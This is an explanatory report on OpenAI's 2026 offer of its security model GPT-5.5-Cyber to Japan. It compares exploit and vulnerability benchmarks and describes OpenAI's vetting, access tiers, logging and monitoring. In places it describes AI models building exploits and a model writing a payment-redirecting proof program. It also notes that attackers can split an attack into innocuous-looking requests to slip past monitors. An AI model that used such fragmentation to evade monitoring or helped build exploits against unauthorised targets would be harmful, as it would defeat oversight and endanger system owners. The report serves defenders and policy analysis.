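*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to hunting for flaws. It used 344 known vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel and the code engines of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, each with millions of lines of code. The model must read the code and produce an input that triggers the flaw. The testers run that input on the flawed, patched and latest versions, and an AI judge decides whether it triggered the right flaw. Lee and colleagues criticised CyberGym for giving away too much, since its descriptions can name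 the function that contains the flaw. In their runs, GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the SEC-bench Pro tasks, five points below the score OpenAI later reported for it.

### Whether the model was comparable to Mythos

Asahi Shimbun described GPT-5.5-Cyber in May as comparable to Claude Mythos. Two weeks earlier, Axios had cited an unnamed person familiar with the model who thought the two were roughly on par. The public test results at that point were for GPT-5.5 rather than GPT-5.5-Cyber, and several compared it with the early version of Mythos Preview.

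Epoch AI traced much of the confusion to Anthropic's two versions of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was very close to the early version, but Project Glasswing participants received a much stronger one in April. Both companies' models also scored near the maximum on several of the older benchmarks, which hid the difference between them.

To get round this, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. The best estimate is that Mythos leads by about four months, but the ranges overlap, so the true gap could be small.

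Most of those benchmarks measure skill at building exploits, where Mythos Preview had a clear advantage. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a set of 41 old flaws in V8. The benchmark keeps an important protection switched on and gives each model 300 turns and several trials. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 program for 21 of the flaws, and no other model in the standard setup did so for any. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, and the benchmark's creators, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, checked the results.

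It is less clear how well the models find flaws, which is what Japanese banks and ministries mostly wanted. The best models already scored close to the maximum on every benchmark for this that Epoch AI knew of. Companies using Mythos Preview published far more vulnerabilities than before, but Anthropic had given them free use of the model, so they may have searched harder. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it found flaws better than the AI tools they had used before.

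In May, then, "comparable" was defensible for finding flaws, which nobody had measured well, but too generous for building exploits. Weakness at building exploits also matters to defenders, because a working exploit is the best proof that a reported flaw is real. Epoch AI thought this was where Mythos Preview had a practical advantage, with fewer false alarms and more accurate ratings of how serious flaws were. The June update probably closed some of the gap, but it is hard to say how much, because the only benchmark in OpenAI's announcement with a score for Mythos 5 was CyberGym, which was nearly saturated. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, so all of these scores describe models as they stood in mid-2026.

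### What the scores mean for a ministry or bank

A Japanese bank can learn something from these results about the widely used software in its systems. The benchmarks contain real flaws from Linux, which its servers may well run, and from browsers, which its staff use. But other people maintain that software, and the bank mainly has to install their patches. The bank most needs to know how the model will do on programs that only it has, such as a payment settlement system that a supplier wrote decades ago and has altered every year since.

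The benchmarks are a poor guide to that. Their software is mostly open source, so models may have seen much of the code, and discussion of it, during training. They also lean towards one kind of mistake. According to *Antiproof* (2026), a paper on an automated system for finding flaws, CyberGym centres on memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or overwrites memory it shouldn't. The refund program handles memory correctly but does things in the wrong order, and to notice this a model has to understand how refunds are supposed to work.

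A bank also has nobody to describe the flaw in advance. *Antiproof* lists 20% as the highest known published detection rate on BountyBench, a collection of flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In that test, a system using Google's Gemini 3 Pro received a whole project and had to find the flaw itself. Gemini 3 Pro is a different and older model, so the task explains only part of the gap between 20% and 85.6%, but GPT-5.5-Cyber's score does not mean it would find 85.6% of a bank's vulnerabilities.

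The June scores also don't measure false alarms or repairs. A model could reproduce every flaw in CyberGym and still send a bank's security team too many mistaken reports when it searches without a description. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) argue in *CyberGym-E2E* that existing tests miss the full path from discovery to repair. Their own test has 920 flaws and also requires the model to write the patch. Even a patch that removes the flaw can be a failure for a bank if it stops the month-end accounts from balancing. OpenAI made a similar point about its own results, saying that what counts in practice is whether a model can find real vulnerabilities, separate them from noise and help people fix them safely.

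Old systems are also harder to test. The model confirms a flaw by running the software, and OpenAI advises customers to do this in an environment isolated from sensitive live systems. A ministry with only one working copy of a 30-year-old records system would first have to build a second. Without that second copy, the model could still read the code, but people would have to check most of the possible flaws it found by hand.

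Greg Barbaccia, the US government's chief information officer, told CyberScoop in April that Mythos, a similar model, could strengthen federal defences, but that its performance in real conditions was still very uncertain.

A bank could learn more by running its own trial. It could give the model a three-year-old version of its payment system, in which auditors have since found and fixed, say, 20 vulnerabilities, without telling it what they were. If the model reported 60 problems, including 12 of the 20, the bank would have a detection rate for its own kind of software. Its staff could then check the other 48 to see how many were false alarms and how many were flaws the auditors had missed.

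## How OpenAI limits and monitors access to the model

OpenAI must approve a bank or ministry as a user before the institution can run a trial like that. Most of the rules behind the limits and audits in OpenAI's offer to Japan come from a vetting programme it started in February 2026 and a plan it published three weeks before the offer.

### The action plan of April 2026

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (29 April 2026) is a nine-page plan for getting AI models to people who defend computer systems. In the introduction, Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, argues against limiting such models to a very small number of approved partners, because criminals will use whatever tools they can get. OpenAI calls its approach "controlled acceleration". It wants to equip defenders quickly while still being able to monitor their use of the models and cut off their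 access.

The plan has five parts. The part most relevant to Japan expands Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), OpenAI's vetting programme, to governments at every level and eventually to democratic allies. Finance comes first among industries. Many small hospitals and water utilities lack the capacity to run such a model themselves, so OpenAI expects to reach them through security companies.

OpenAI's rule for controlling a model after release is to vet and monitor users more closely the more the model can do or the less it refuses. If the risk grows, the company can block more requests, lower a customer's usage limits, make users log in again, move them to a lower access level or end their access.

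In the other three parts, OpenAI promises to share information about attackers with governments and rival AI companies, to protect its models against theft by outsiders and its own staff, and to help ordinary people with tasks such as spotting scams. The company drew up the plan after talking to American federal and state officials, and the text never names Japan.

### Applying for access

TAC is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's overall cybersecurity initiative. Daybreak also includes a programme for security companies, a code-scanning tool called Codex Security, Government Trusted Access for Cyber (GTAC), and Patch the Planet, which pays researchers to help the maintainers of open-source software. By November 2026 OpenAI was calling TAC "Daybreak Access", but the vetting of applicants was much the same.

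When TAC began in February, OpenAI offered individuals an automated identity check and gave a few organisations more permissive models. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. By 3 September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

Individuals, companies and governments can apply, although individuals must be at least 18 and OpenAI does not offer the programme in every region. An individual has to show a government identity document and pass "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out. OpenAI also considers other information, such as the condition of the person's device. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI uses the identity firm Persona for these checks.

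To apply, an employee with authority to sign for the organisation describes the planned security work, goes through an identity check and accepts the legal terms. OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay version of the application form, gives the terms in English, and OpenAI also publishes them in Japanese. A customer that gives false information breaches the contract.

OpenAI can check an applicant's identity much more easily than her intentions. Documents can prove that she works for a bank. If she says she plans to test the bank's refund software, OpenAI can ask for more information, but it mostly has to rely on her word and her signature.

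OpenAI says it considers identity, risk, the intended use and how far the applicant could strengthen security for others. It has not published how it weighs these or how many applicants it rejects. Its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind it. In April the company promised "clear, objective criteria", but applicants still can't see the standard they have to meet.

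### What each level permits

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised its two vetted access levels from May, GPT-5.5 with TAC and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved users the company's general models with looser safeguards, and Red adds models trained for security work.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red access, completed 95.0% of the requests in OpenAI's test of sensitive security tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access. A ministry with Blue access could get help reviewing code or checking a patch, but the model would refuse nearly all requests like those in the test, such as one for a way to bypass a login. An announcement that an organisation has "access" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the level.

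By late November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, though a few had it as an exception. OpenAI was keeping GPT-5.5-Cyber only for customers who already had it, and planned to remove it from its API (the connection through which a customer's software uses a model) on 1 February 2027. Organisations that wanted GPT-6 Cyber, the newest security model, needed another approval in addition to Red.

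After approval, an administrator must still turn on the looser settings for particular staff or projects before they take effect. A bank with 300 programmers could enable the settings for only three specialists. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, those specialists would also have to switch the settings on themselves before making a request.

Some uses are prohibited at every access level. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5とGPT‑5.5‑CyberでTrusted Access for Cyberを拡大* (2026), the Japanese version of the 7 May announcement, the safeguards still block stealing login details, avoiding detection, keeping hidden access to a system, spreading malicious software and exploiting other people's systems. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy also covers ordinary security techniques used without permission. A bank may send the paired refund requests to its own test copy of the software, but it would break the rules if it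 used the same program to send them to a supplier's live server without asking.

OpenAI often can't tell from a request who owns the target server. In June it planned to work with customers on adding identifiers for the systems they operate, which would let it check a target against a list of those systems. Without such a list, OpenAI relies largely on what the customer tells it.

### Logins, logs and loss of access

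An attacker with a stolen login could skip the vetting. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting designed to resist phishing (the use of fake websites or messages to trick people into giving up their passwords). Organisations could instead certify that their own login systems had similar protection.

In August OpenAI announced that individuals would also need a physical security key, a small device that stores a login secret nobody can copy from it. Existing users had until 1 October to comply. Anyone who removes the key from their account can lose access, and would then have to verify their identity again and reapply.

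A key can't stop an employee from misusing his own login, so OpenAI also monitors use. By default it keeps logs of API requests for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, the model's answers and the results of automated filters. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if they are needed to protect its services or other people. In the April plan, the company also described checking past activity against intelligence about known attackers to find hostile users and hijacked accounts.

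"Audit measures" probably meant this kind of monitoring. The TAC terms contain no audit clause and don't provide for an independent auditor, but customers must report suspected misuse of their logins, and OpenAI can demand further documents. OpenAI has not published what sets off an alert, how often a person reads a flagged conversation, or who would read one from a foreign government's account.

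The terms let OpenAI suspend or end a customer's access "in its sole discretion", without a refund, and set no notice period. Customers must also compensate OpenAI if their misuse leads to third-party claims, unless they are government bodies that cannot legally agree to this.

OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access after a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Organisations go through a different process, but a ministry that plans its patching around the model would still need a way to continue patching without it.

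### The separate procedure for governments

In April, government applicants went through the same vetting as companies, Axios reported. By late May, OpenAI had a separate procedure, GTAC. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told reporters in Seoul on 27 May that public institutions often have different requirements from private companies, according to DigitalToday.

Under the terms, GTAC users must be doing authorised defensive work for an approved government mission, for a government's own systems, or for protected infrastructure that a government has validated. They may not use GTAC for ordinary corporate security or to build products. Suppose a supplier maintains a ministry's records system and a bank's payment system. It could search the ministry's system under GTAC, but it would need TAC for the bank's, unless the government had validated that system as protected infrastructure.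 OpenAI has not published how a government validates infrastructure.

The terms also rule out offensive operations, so Japan's police and Self-Defense Forces probably could not use GTAC to disable attackers' servers, even where the active cyber defence law allowed it.

Kwon said GTAC always provides the latest models and is not tied to a particular one. This matters because the models go out of date quickly. GPT-5.5-Cyber is due to leave the API little more than eight months after OpenAI offered it to Japan. Kwon promised later models "as quickly as possible" but gave no timetable. Companies need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, but OpenAI has not published whether GTAC members do too.

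GTAC customers pay by the token, at a price that OpenAI's sales team agrees with each of them and that isn't public. As a rough guide, *Daybreak Red*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists GPT-5.6-Cyber at $13.75 per million tokens sent to the model and $82.50 per million that it writes. At those rates, a review that sent 80 million tokens and got back 5 million would cost about $1,500, probably much less than the cost of the staff time needed to check the results.

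Kwon described the latest models and token pricing as features of the whole programme, but his main assurance about data applied only to South Korea. He said that OpenAI already offered data residency there and that "processed data remains in the country". He added that some customers could choose not to have OpenAI store their data at all.

OpenAI's later API documentation describes more limited terms. Customers in Japan and South Korea can have OpenAI store their content in their own country, but OpenAI does not offer local processing in either country, so it may process the content abroad and keep it there temporarily. The arrangement does not cover account or usage data. Customers also need OpenAI's approval and pay 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026. GTAC members may have better terms, but OpenAI has not published any for Japan.

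### An invented ministry's scan

A hypothetical Japanese ministry pays subsidies to farmers through software it owns. In November 2026, its six-person security team decides to search that software for flaws.

The team leader fills in OpenAI's application, *Request Daybreak Access*, whose first question is whether the applicant is a government body or working for one. OpenAI learns the ministry's name, the team leader's identity and the kind of work the team plans. The team does not have to reveal any weakness yet. The ministry learns whether OpenAI has approved it, but not how OpenAI assessed the application.

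After approval, the ministry's administrator gives two of the six access. OpenAI can link their requests to the ministry's account. The two copy the payment software to a machine with no connection to the live system, as OpenAI advises, and ask the model to search the copy.

The model finds that a clerk in one regional office can change the bank account on a claim filed in another. It writes a short program that proves this by redirecting a test payment. The two specialists can see the code, the flaw and the program. All of this has also passed through OpenAI's servers, possibly outside Japan, because the model has to read code to search it.

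One of OpenAI's automated filters flags the program, since redirecting payments looks like theft. Under the default settings, the code and the program can stay in OpenAI's logs for 30 days, where its staff may be able to read them. If the ministry needs 60 days to write, test and install a patch, then for half of that time a foreign company could hold working instructions for stealing farm subsidies, and anyone who broke into the logs would have them too.

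So the ministry has good reason to ask OpenAI to retain no data, but OpenAI's reluctance is also reasonable. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains that an attacker can split an attack into requests that each look like ordinary research, so only someone who sees them together will notice it. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit its permissive models for customers whose use it could not see.

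On 19 August OpenAI announced a partial answer called Private Safety Processing. Under this system, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the ministry would keep the conversations in storage it controls. Automated software would look for patterns across them and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert, while the ministry would receive the full details.

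The ministry would then have to decide how to respond to the alert about the redirected payment. OpenAI could suspend the ministry's access based on the category and severity alone. To appeal, the ministry could show OpenAI the conversation, but that would reveal the unpatched flaw. The ministry could instead patch the flaw first and appeal afterwards, but it would then be without the model when it needed help with the patch.

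OpenAI has also reserved the right to change these arrangements for particular customers. After giving written notice, it can store flagged content and let its staff read it if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI has not published a statement on whether it would use this power against a government.

None of this was available in May, and OpenAI planned to start introducing it only in September. A ministry that began in the summer had to accept the logs or ask for an exemption that might have limited which models it could use. Anthropic's customers had a similar problem. In August, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic was keeping business customers' data for 30 days if they used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic soon agreed to soften this rule.

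### Access through security companies

Many organisations will never apply because they have nobody who could run the model. On 22 June OpenAI launched the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program for them. It lets security companies use GPT-5.5 with TAC in products and services for their customers. Axios reported that approved organisations had until then mainly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test.

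Partners keep the login to the model and provide its results to customers. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, a partner can build the model into a product with a limited set of functions or have its own trained staff operate it for the customer. OpenAI helps build and test the safeguards before launch. The partners include Trend Micro, headquartered in Tokyo. In August, OpenAI extended the programme to both Blue and Red, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

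A small Japanese hospital could benefit from the model through its security company, without learning to use it. But the company would then know the hospital's weaknesses, and OpenAI might too, depending on how the company stores its data. The company would also become a more attractive target, since a thief who took over its account could learn the weaknesses of many customers. TechInformed pointed out that OpenAI's plan shifts more of the risk of poor oversight onto such companies. It cited the security firm Guardz, which found that abuse of remote-management tools, which outside IT providers use to run their customers' computers, made up 26% of the threats it detected.

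### Broad access or a narrow circle

OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their strongest security models in spring 2026, but they set different limits on who could use them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 initial partners through Project Glasswing. Kwon said in Seoul that OpenAI had enough computing capacity to offer broader access than that. In April OpenAI had argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

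The best reason for broad access is that so much software has only one user. Anthropic's partners can protect many people by fixing widely used products, but none of them will look at the hypothetical ministry's subsidy system. The ministry needs its own access or a security company that will search the system on its behalf. OpenAI also expects other developers and freely available models to catch up soon, which would end the head start.

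Anthropic gives access to a smaller group than OpenAI does, so fewer people can lose or misuse a login. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its access. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 5% with 50 organisations and about 86% with 2,000. OpenAI does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

That calculation overstates the difference in some ways. It treats all access as equally dangerous, but many of OpenAI's 2,000 organisations and workspaces may have only Blue, which refuses most of the riskiest requests. OpenAI has not published how many have Red. OpenAI can also cancel a stolen login, though a thief might already have built several exploits by then. Access can also leak from a small group of users, as it reportedly did from Anthropic's in April.

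Limiting access to a small group therefore brings most of the benefit for widely used software, with much less risk. It brings almost no benefit for the systems that Japanese ministries and banks had built for themselves, so Japan had more to gain from OpenAI's broader approach than the American technology companies already in Anthropic's group. But broad access can also endanger people who don't benefit from it. An attacker could steal a login from a careless company in one country and use it against a hospital in another that had no say in whom OpenAI approved.

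## What OpenAI promised in Tokyo on 21 May 2026

OpenAI made its offer at a briefing for the Japanese media, where it also showed several cyber defence programmes. MEXC's *Japan weighs OpenAI cyber tools as government rethinks AI nationalism* called the visit a "sales pitch", which is fair, since customers pay to use the model and OpenAI already had partners selling its products in Japan. One of them, NTT Data, aimed for 100 billion yen in OpenAI-related sales by the end of fiscal 2027, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI deepens Japan footprint with Hitachi deal*.

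OpenAI, represented by Nakasone, made the offer conditional on limits on who could use GPT-5.5-Cyber and audits of that use. The limits were not specific to Japan, since a Japanese ministry would need approval just as an American power company did.

It is harder to tell what OpenAI meant by an audit. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys Advanced Cyber Defense AI Model in Japan*, a machine-written news summary, refers to "secure, monitored deployment". That fits the logs and automated filters OpenAI already used with other customers, but those would supply only some of the information an audit needs. For example, if a ministry employee used the model to probe a supplier's server, only the ministry could easily find out whether the supplier had agreed to the test, and it would first have to know about the employee's request to the model.

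The ministry would have good reason to keep its own records. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of the application form, makes a customer responsible for everything its staff do with their approved logins. On 21 May OpenAI left open whether it would share its logs with the ministry, and whether anyone in Japan could check how OpenAI's own staff handled the ministry's data.

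### How firm the offer was

Japanese news organisations gave different accounts of the offer. Kyodo News wrote that OpenAI "will provide" the model to the government and some companies. Asahi Shimbun, citing Jason Kwon, wrote that OpenAI planned to supply it to some Japanese companies soon. Nikkei Asia reported in *OpenAI weighs letting Japan access new Mythos-class cybersecurity AI* that the company was only "considering" giving Japan the model.

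Kyodo and Asahi differ mainly over who would get the model. Both reports can be right, because OpenAI handles companies and governments separately, and Kwon may have expected the companies to be ready first. Six days later, OpenAI confirmed that Japan was joining its programme for governments, which supports Kyodo's longer list of recipients.

Asahi also gave the timing as "soon", which turned out to allow a fairly long wait. On 17 June, almost four weeks after the briefing, Hitachi (2026) announced that it "plans to gain access" to OpenAI's security models. Hitachi may not have been one of the companies Kwon had in mind, but it is a large supplier that had been working with OpenAI since October 2025.

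Nikkei's wording is the most cautious. Nikkei may have published before the briefing, in which case the announcement made its report out of date. If it published afterwards, it was more guarded than Kyodo about the same offer, with some reason, because each organisation still had to apply and OpenAI could refuse. A Japanese power company that read Kyodo's report on 21 May could have applied the next morning, but it would have been unwise to plan its summer repairs around getting access to the model.

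The coverage stayed inconsistent into June. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* still described OpenAI as having "signaled its intent" to supply Japan, while Computer Weekly wrote that Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama had confirmed in May that some financial institutions already had access. But according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), she told reporters on 29 May that OpenAI would provide access, as set out in a memorandum and in coordination with the US government.

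So OpenAI had publicly committed itself to supplying Japan, but the briefing did not guarantee the model to any particular ministry or company.

### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI did not say which parts of the government would get the model. This affects which systems benefit, because under the terms for Government Trusted Access for Cyber (GTAC), OpenAI approves a customer for particular government work or systems. If it approved the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) only for the NCO's own systems, the ministry responsible for pensions could not use that approval to search the pension records system.

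The number of users was also left undecided. An organisation may give access only to staff with a legitimate need for it, and may not share its approved logins with outsiders without OpenAI's written consent. A ministry with five logins, for example, could not lend them to a supplier's 50 engineers to work through a backlog of old code without that consent.

OpenAI gave no price, end date or location for the data. It also did not say what would happen when a newer model replaced GPT-5.5-Cyber. This soon became a practical problem because Japanese ministries submit their budget requests around the end of August for the fiscal year that begins the following April. A ministry that asked in August 2026 for money to use GPT-5.5-Cyber from April 2027 would have been budgeting for a model that OpenAI later decided to withdraw from its API two months before the fiscal year began.

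A promise of "the latest model" would solve that problem, but the ministry would then be asking for money without knowing what the next model would cost. It could estimate the number of tokens from a trial on one system, but a newer model might have a different price per token or use more tokens for the same search.

### Japan's place in the government programme

Kwon held a press briefing in Seoul on 27 May about OpenAI's plans for South Korea. According to DigitalToday, OpenAI confirmed there that Japan and South Korea were GTAC's first Asian partners, joining after the United States and Canada. Korean news outlets called South Korea the third country to join. It shared third place with Japan, so Korea JoongAng Daily's *OpenAI to expand Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to Korea* counted four member countries.

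Kwon described GTAC as offering the latest models at negotiated token prices. This settled in principle what would happen when a new model came out and how Japan would pay, but not where Japan's data would be kept.

But joining GTAC did not give officials immediate use of the model. On 27 May South Korea's science ministry announced that it had secured access to OpenAI's latest models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. The same day, Kwon told reporters that OpenAI was "pretty close to finalizing access" for Korean government staff. DigitalToday explained that Korean institutions still had to be authorised, after which they could start at once. Japan joined at the same time, so its ministries may well have been at a similar stage.

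South Korea's membership also shows that Japan's access was not exclusive, contrary to Cryptopolitan's headline, *Japan gets exclusive access to OpenAI's newest cyber security tool*. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, carried the same article without the word "exclusive" in the headline.

OpenAI had approached several other countries first. Axios reported that in April the company briefed American federal agencies, state governments and the "Five Eyes" allies on an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Japan does not belong to the Five Eyes, a close intelligence-sharing group made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

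Companies in South Korea could join Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) from about mid-April. By 27 May OpenAI was also discussing GTAC with European countries, according to Financial News' *OpenAI, as a Korean partner, helps build cybersecurity systems* (2026).

OpenAI restricted access to the model, which may be what the headline writer meant. But the restrictions applied to users everywhere and gave Japan no special position.

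Exclusive access would also have gone against OpenAI's preference for broad access. Kwon expected these capabilities to be far more widespread within a year anyway. Exclusivity would not have helped Japan much either, because Japan benefits when other countries find flaws in software that Japanese ministries use.

### The Japan Cyber Action Plan

OpenAI followed the briefing with a "Japan Cyber Action Plan", which the technology news site Internet Watch had covered by 2 June. According to Internet Watch's headline, which PulseAugur's *NTT Group trials AI-powered robots for industrial inspection* reproduces, the plan aims to strengthen Japan's cyber defences and make critical sectors more resilient.

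Resilience means being able to keep essential services running during an attack and restore them afterwards. GPT-5.5-Cyber can help by finding flaws before an intruder does, but a railway whose signalling computers have already failed depends more on the backups and contingency plans the government asked for in its 18 May alert.

The best-documented part of the plan is access for companies. Hitachi described its planned use of TAC as part of the plan, and said the plan was meant to provide advanced AI "responsibly" to trusted defenders in Japan's critical sectors. TAC existed before the plan.

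Hitachi's involvement matters because, unlike a bank, it can repair the software it supplies. It develops systems for essential services and has about 15,000 in operation in Japan. If, for example, Hitachi found a flaw in a component it had used in systems for 40 hospitals, railways and banks, it could start on a repair for all 40 customers at once, without waiting for one of them to report the flaw.

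In the same announcement, Hitachi described a second project with OpenAI, separate from the cyber plan. Engineers from both companies will use Codex to work out how old systems function so that customers can move safely to new ones. They will start with financial institutions.

This could also matter a good deal for security. Hitachi pointed out that many companies no longer fully understand their old systems because the engineers who knew them have retired. A bank in that position may hesitate to install even a small patch in case it breaks something nobody remembers. Codex could help by showing which other parts of the system depend on the code being changed.

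The plan therefore gives a better idea of the companies OpenAI had in mind, which are those in critical sectors and their suppliers, and of the intended work. Hitachi lists finding, ranking and repairing vulnerabilities and checking the repairs, with people overseeing the process.

It is still unclear which model a company like Hitachi would receive. Hitachi referred only to OpenAI's "AI models for cybersecurity", and TAC also covered ordinary GPT-5.5, so a Japanese company could take part in the plan without using the model reported on 21 May. Hitachi also did not explain in its announcement who would audit its use or how long its access would last.

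### The Korean version

OpenAI had launched a similar "Korea Cyber Action Plan" at the Seoul briefing. Financial News' *OpenAI to Provide South Korea With Its Latest AI Cybersecurity Framework* (2026) lists its parts: briefings and demonstrations of the latest models, access for the government and public institutions, and the extension of TAC to major companies in key industries. Japan received something similar to each part through the Tokyo briefing, GTAC membership and TAC access for companies, so OpenAI probably used much the same template for both countries.

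OpenAI also promised to help Korean organisations build security into software from the design stage, which resembles the "secure by design" advice in Japan's package of 18 May. Access to a model isn't enough to achieve this. A supplier would have to use the model while writing a program, and be willing to delay the release if it found a serious flaw shortly before.

South Korea had clearer arrangements for its government. On 18 May OpenAI's Sasha Baker demonstrated the models to several ministries, the country's financial regulator and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), among others. KISA then became responsible for putting the agreement into practice, so Korean public institutions that wanted the model knew which agency to ask. OpenAI had not named a Japanese counterpart to KISA at the Tokyo briefing, though the NCO would be the natural choice.

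Japan was further ahead than South Korea in arranging cooperation with OpenAI on safety. Japan AISI signed its memorandum with OpenAI on 29 May. Two days earlier, Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea's science ministry had asked OpenAI to work with the country's AI safety institute on evaluations and joint research, and that OpenAI had agreed to "actively review" the proposal. Kwon sounded more definite at the Seoul briefing. He said OpenAI would use its experience with the American and British institutes to help South Korea build up its safety work faster.

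The two countries also had different prospects of getting Claude Mythos. South Korea wanted to join Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but Asia Business Daily counted 52 companies and institutions in the programme, none of them Korean. Korea JoongAng Daily described the country's efforts as stalled. In late May, OpenAI's offer was South Korea's only clear way to get a restricted model of this kind, while Katayama was already telling reporters that Japan would soon have Mythos as well.

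## Who in Japan received access, and what they did with it

By early December 2026, more than six months after the offer, neither OpenAI nor the Japanese government had publicly named a ministry or agency that was using GPT-5.5-Cyber. The best-documented Japanese user of OpenAI's security technology was SoftBank, which searched about 700 of its own systems. Japan's three largest banks very probably received access too, but neither they nor the finance minister confirmed it when the news broke in May.

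### The government

Japan joined GTAC, OpenAI's access programme for governments, in May, but one can't tell from a country's membership which of its ministries have applied or what they have searched.

Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama came closest to naming a government body that would use the model. At her press conference on 29 May, she said she would work with Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, and with the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO). She described the NCO as a partner in coordinating the response but did not say its staff would use the model.

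The silence about government use of the model is weak evidence that there was none. A ministry searching its pension records system for flaws might keep that secret so that attackers don't hurry to exploit a flaw before it is repaired. But that is no reason to withhold the name of a coordinating body, and OpenAI has named such bodies in South Korea and elsewhere. On 23 September, for example, OpenAI announced that it would work with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation to offer the country's government access to Daybreak. Japanese officials may well have used the model without disclosing it, but the public has no way to check.

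In November, the Digital Agency decided to expand its use of OpenAI's technology, but for office work. It planned to add a service running on OpenAI's most advanced language model to Gennai, its AI tool for government staff, according to AiSeek's *Japan’s Digital Agency to Add OpenAI’s Frontier LLM Service to ‘Gennai’* (2026), an automated news summary. The agency gave no launch date or number of users.

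By then, intruders had broken into the systems of dozens of companies and government agencies in Japan and leaked client data, and the government announced an emergency package, according to Associated Press' *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026). There is no public record of whether any of the victims had GPT-5.5-Cyber, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password doesn't need a software flaw, so these attacks don't show that the model failed.

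### The memorandum with Japan AISI

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) signed its memorandum with OpenAI on the day of Katayama's press conference. The two sides agreed to exchange views on safety in particular industries and to share knowledge of evaluation methods. They will also keep discussing how to design safety tests and benchmarks that work across countries. On cybersecurity, they agreed only to explore whether they could cooperate.

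Japan AISI's published summary mentions no access to a model, so its staff could ask OpenAI how to design a test for hospital software but would need separate permission to run that test on GPT-5.5-Cyber. By then, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested both GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Japan's government had assigned technical support to Japan AISI in its package of 18 May, and the memorandum helps with that mainly by giving the institute people at OpenAI to ask.

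Katayama also mentioned a memorandum that day, which she said set out OpenAI's plan to give certain financial institutions access. She was probably talking about a different agreement from the one Japan AISI summarized, since that summary mentions neither banks nor access. The agreement she described has not become public.

### What Katayama said about the banks

Just after meeting Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Katayama said that OpenAI would provide certain Japanese financial institutions with GPT-5.5-Cyber, in coordination with the US government. A reporter asked whether Kwon had said that access had been granted or that it would be. According to the Financial Services Agency, she replied that her understanding was that "access has been granted, and that work will now begin".

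The two statements are consistent if, on 29 May, OpenAI had approved the banks to use a model but their staff had not yet started. The looser settings take effect only after an approved customer turns them on for particular employees.

It is unclear which model they were allowed to use. Katayama referred to GPT-5.5-Cyber in her opening remarks but to GPT-5.5 in some of her answers, and Reuters reported access to GPT-5.5. A bank that followed OpenAI's advice to start with GPT-5.5 could have reviewed its code for months without using GPT-5.5-Cyber.

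Katayama would not name the banks, saying that they were OpenAI's customers and that reporters should ask the parties themselves, but she described them as "major institutions of the kind you would imagine". The day before, unnamed sources had said that MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank expected to get access, according to Jiji Press' *Japan’s 3 Megabanks to Gain Access to OpenAI’s New AI Model* (2026). The three banks planned to use the model to defend against cyberattacks and also wanted Mythos.

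Nikkei named the same three banks that Thursday. Jiji and Nikkei may have spoken to the same people, so their reports may not be independent confirmation. When Reuters asked the banks, MUFG and Mizuho declined to comment, and Sumitomo Mitsui was not immediately available. The Next Web then wrongly implied that Katayama had named all three herself. Together, the reports and her hint make it very likely that the three banks received access.

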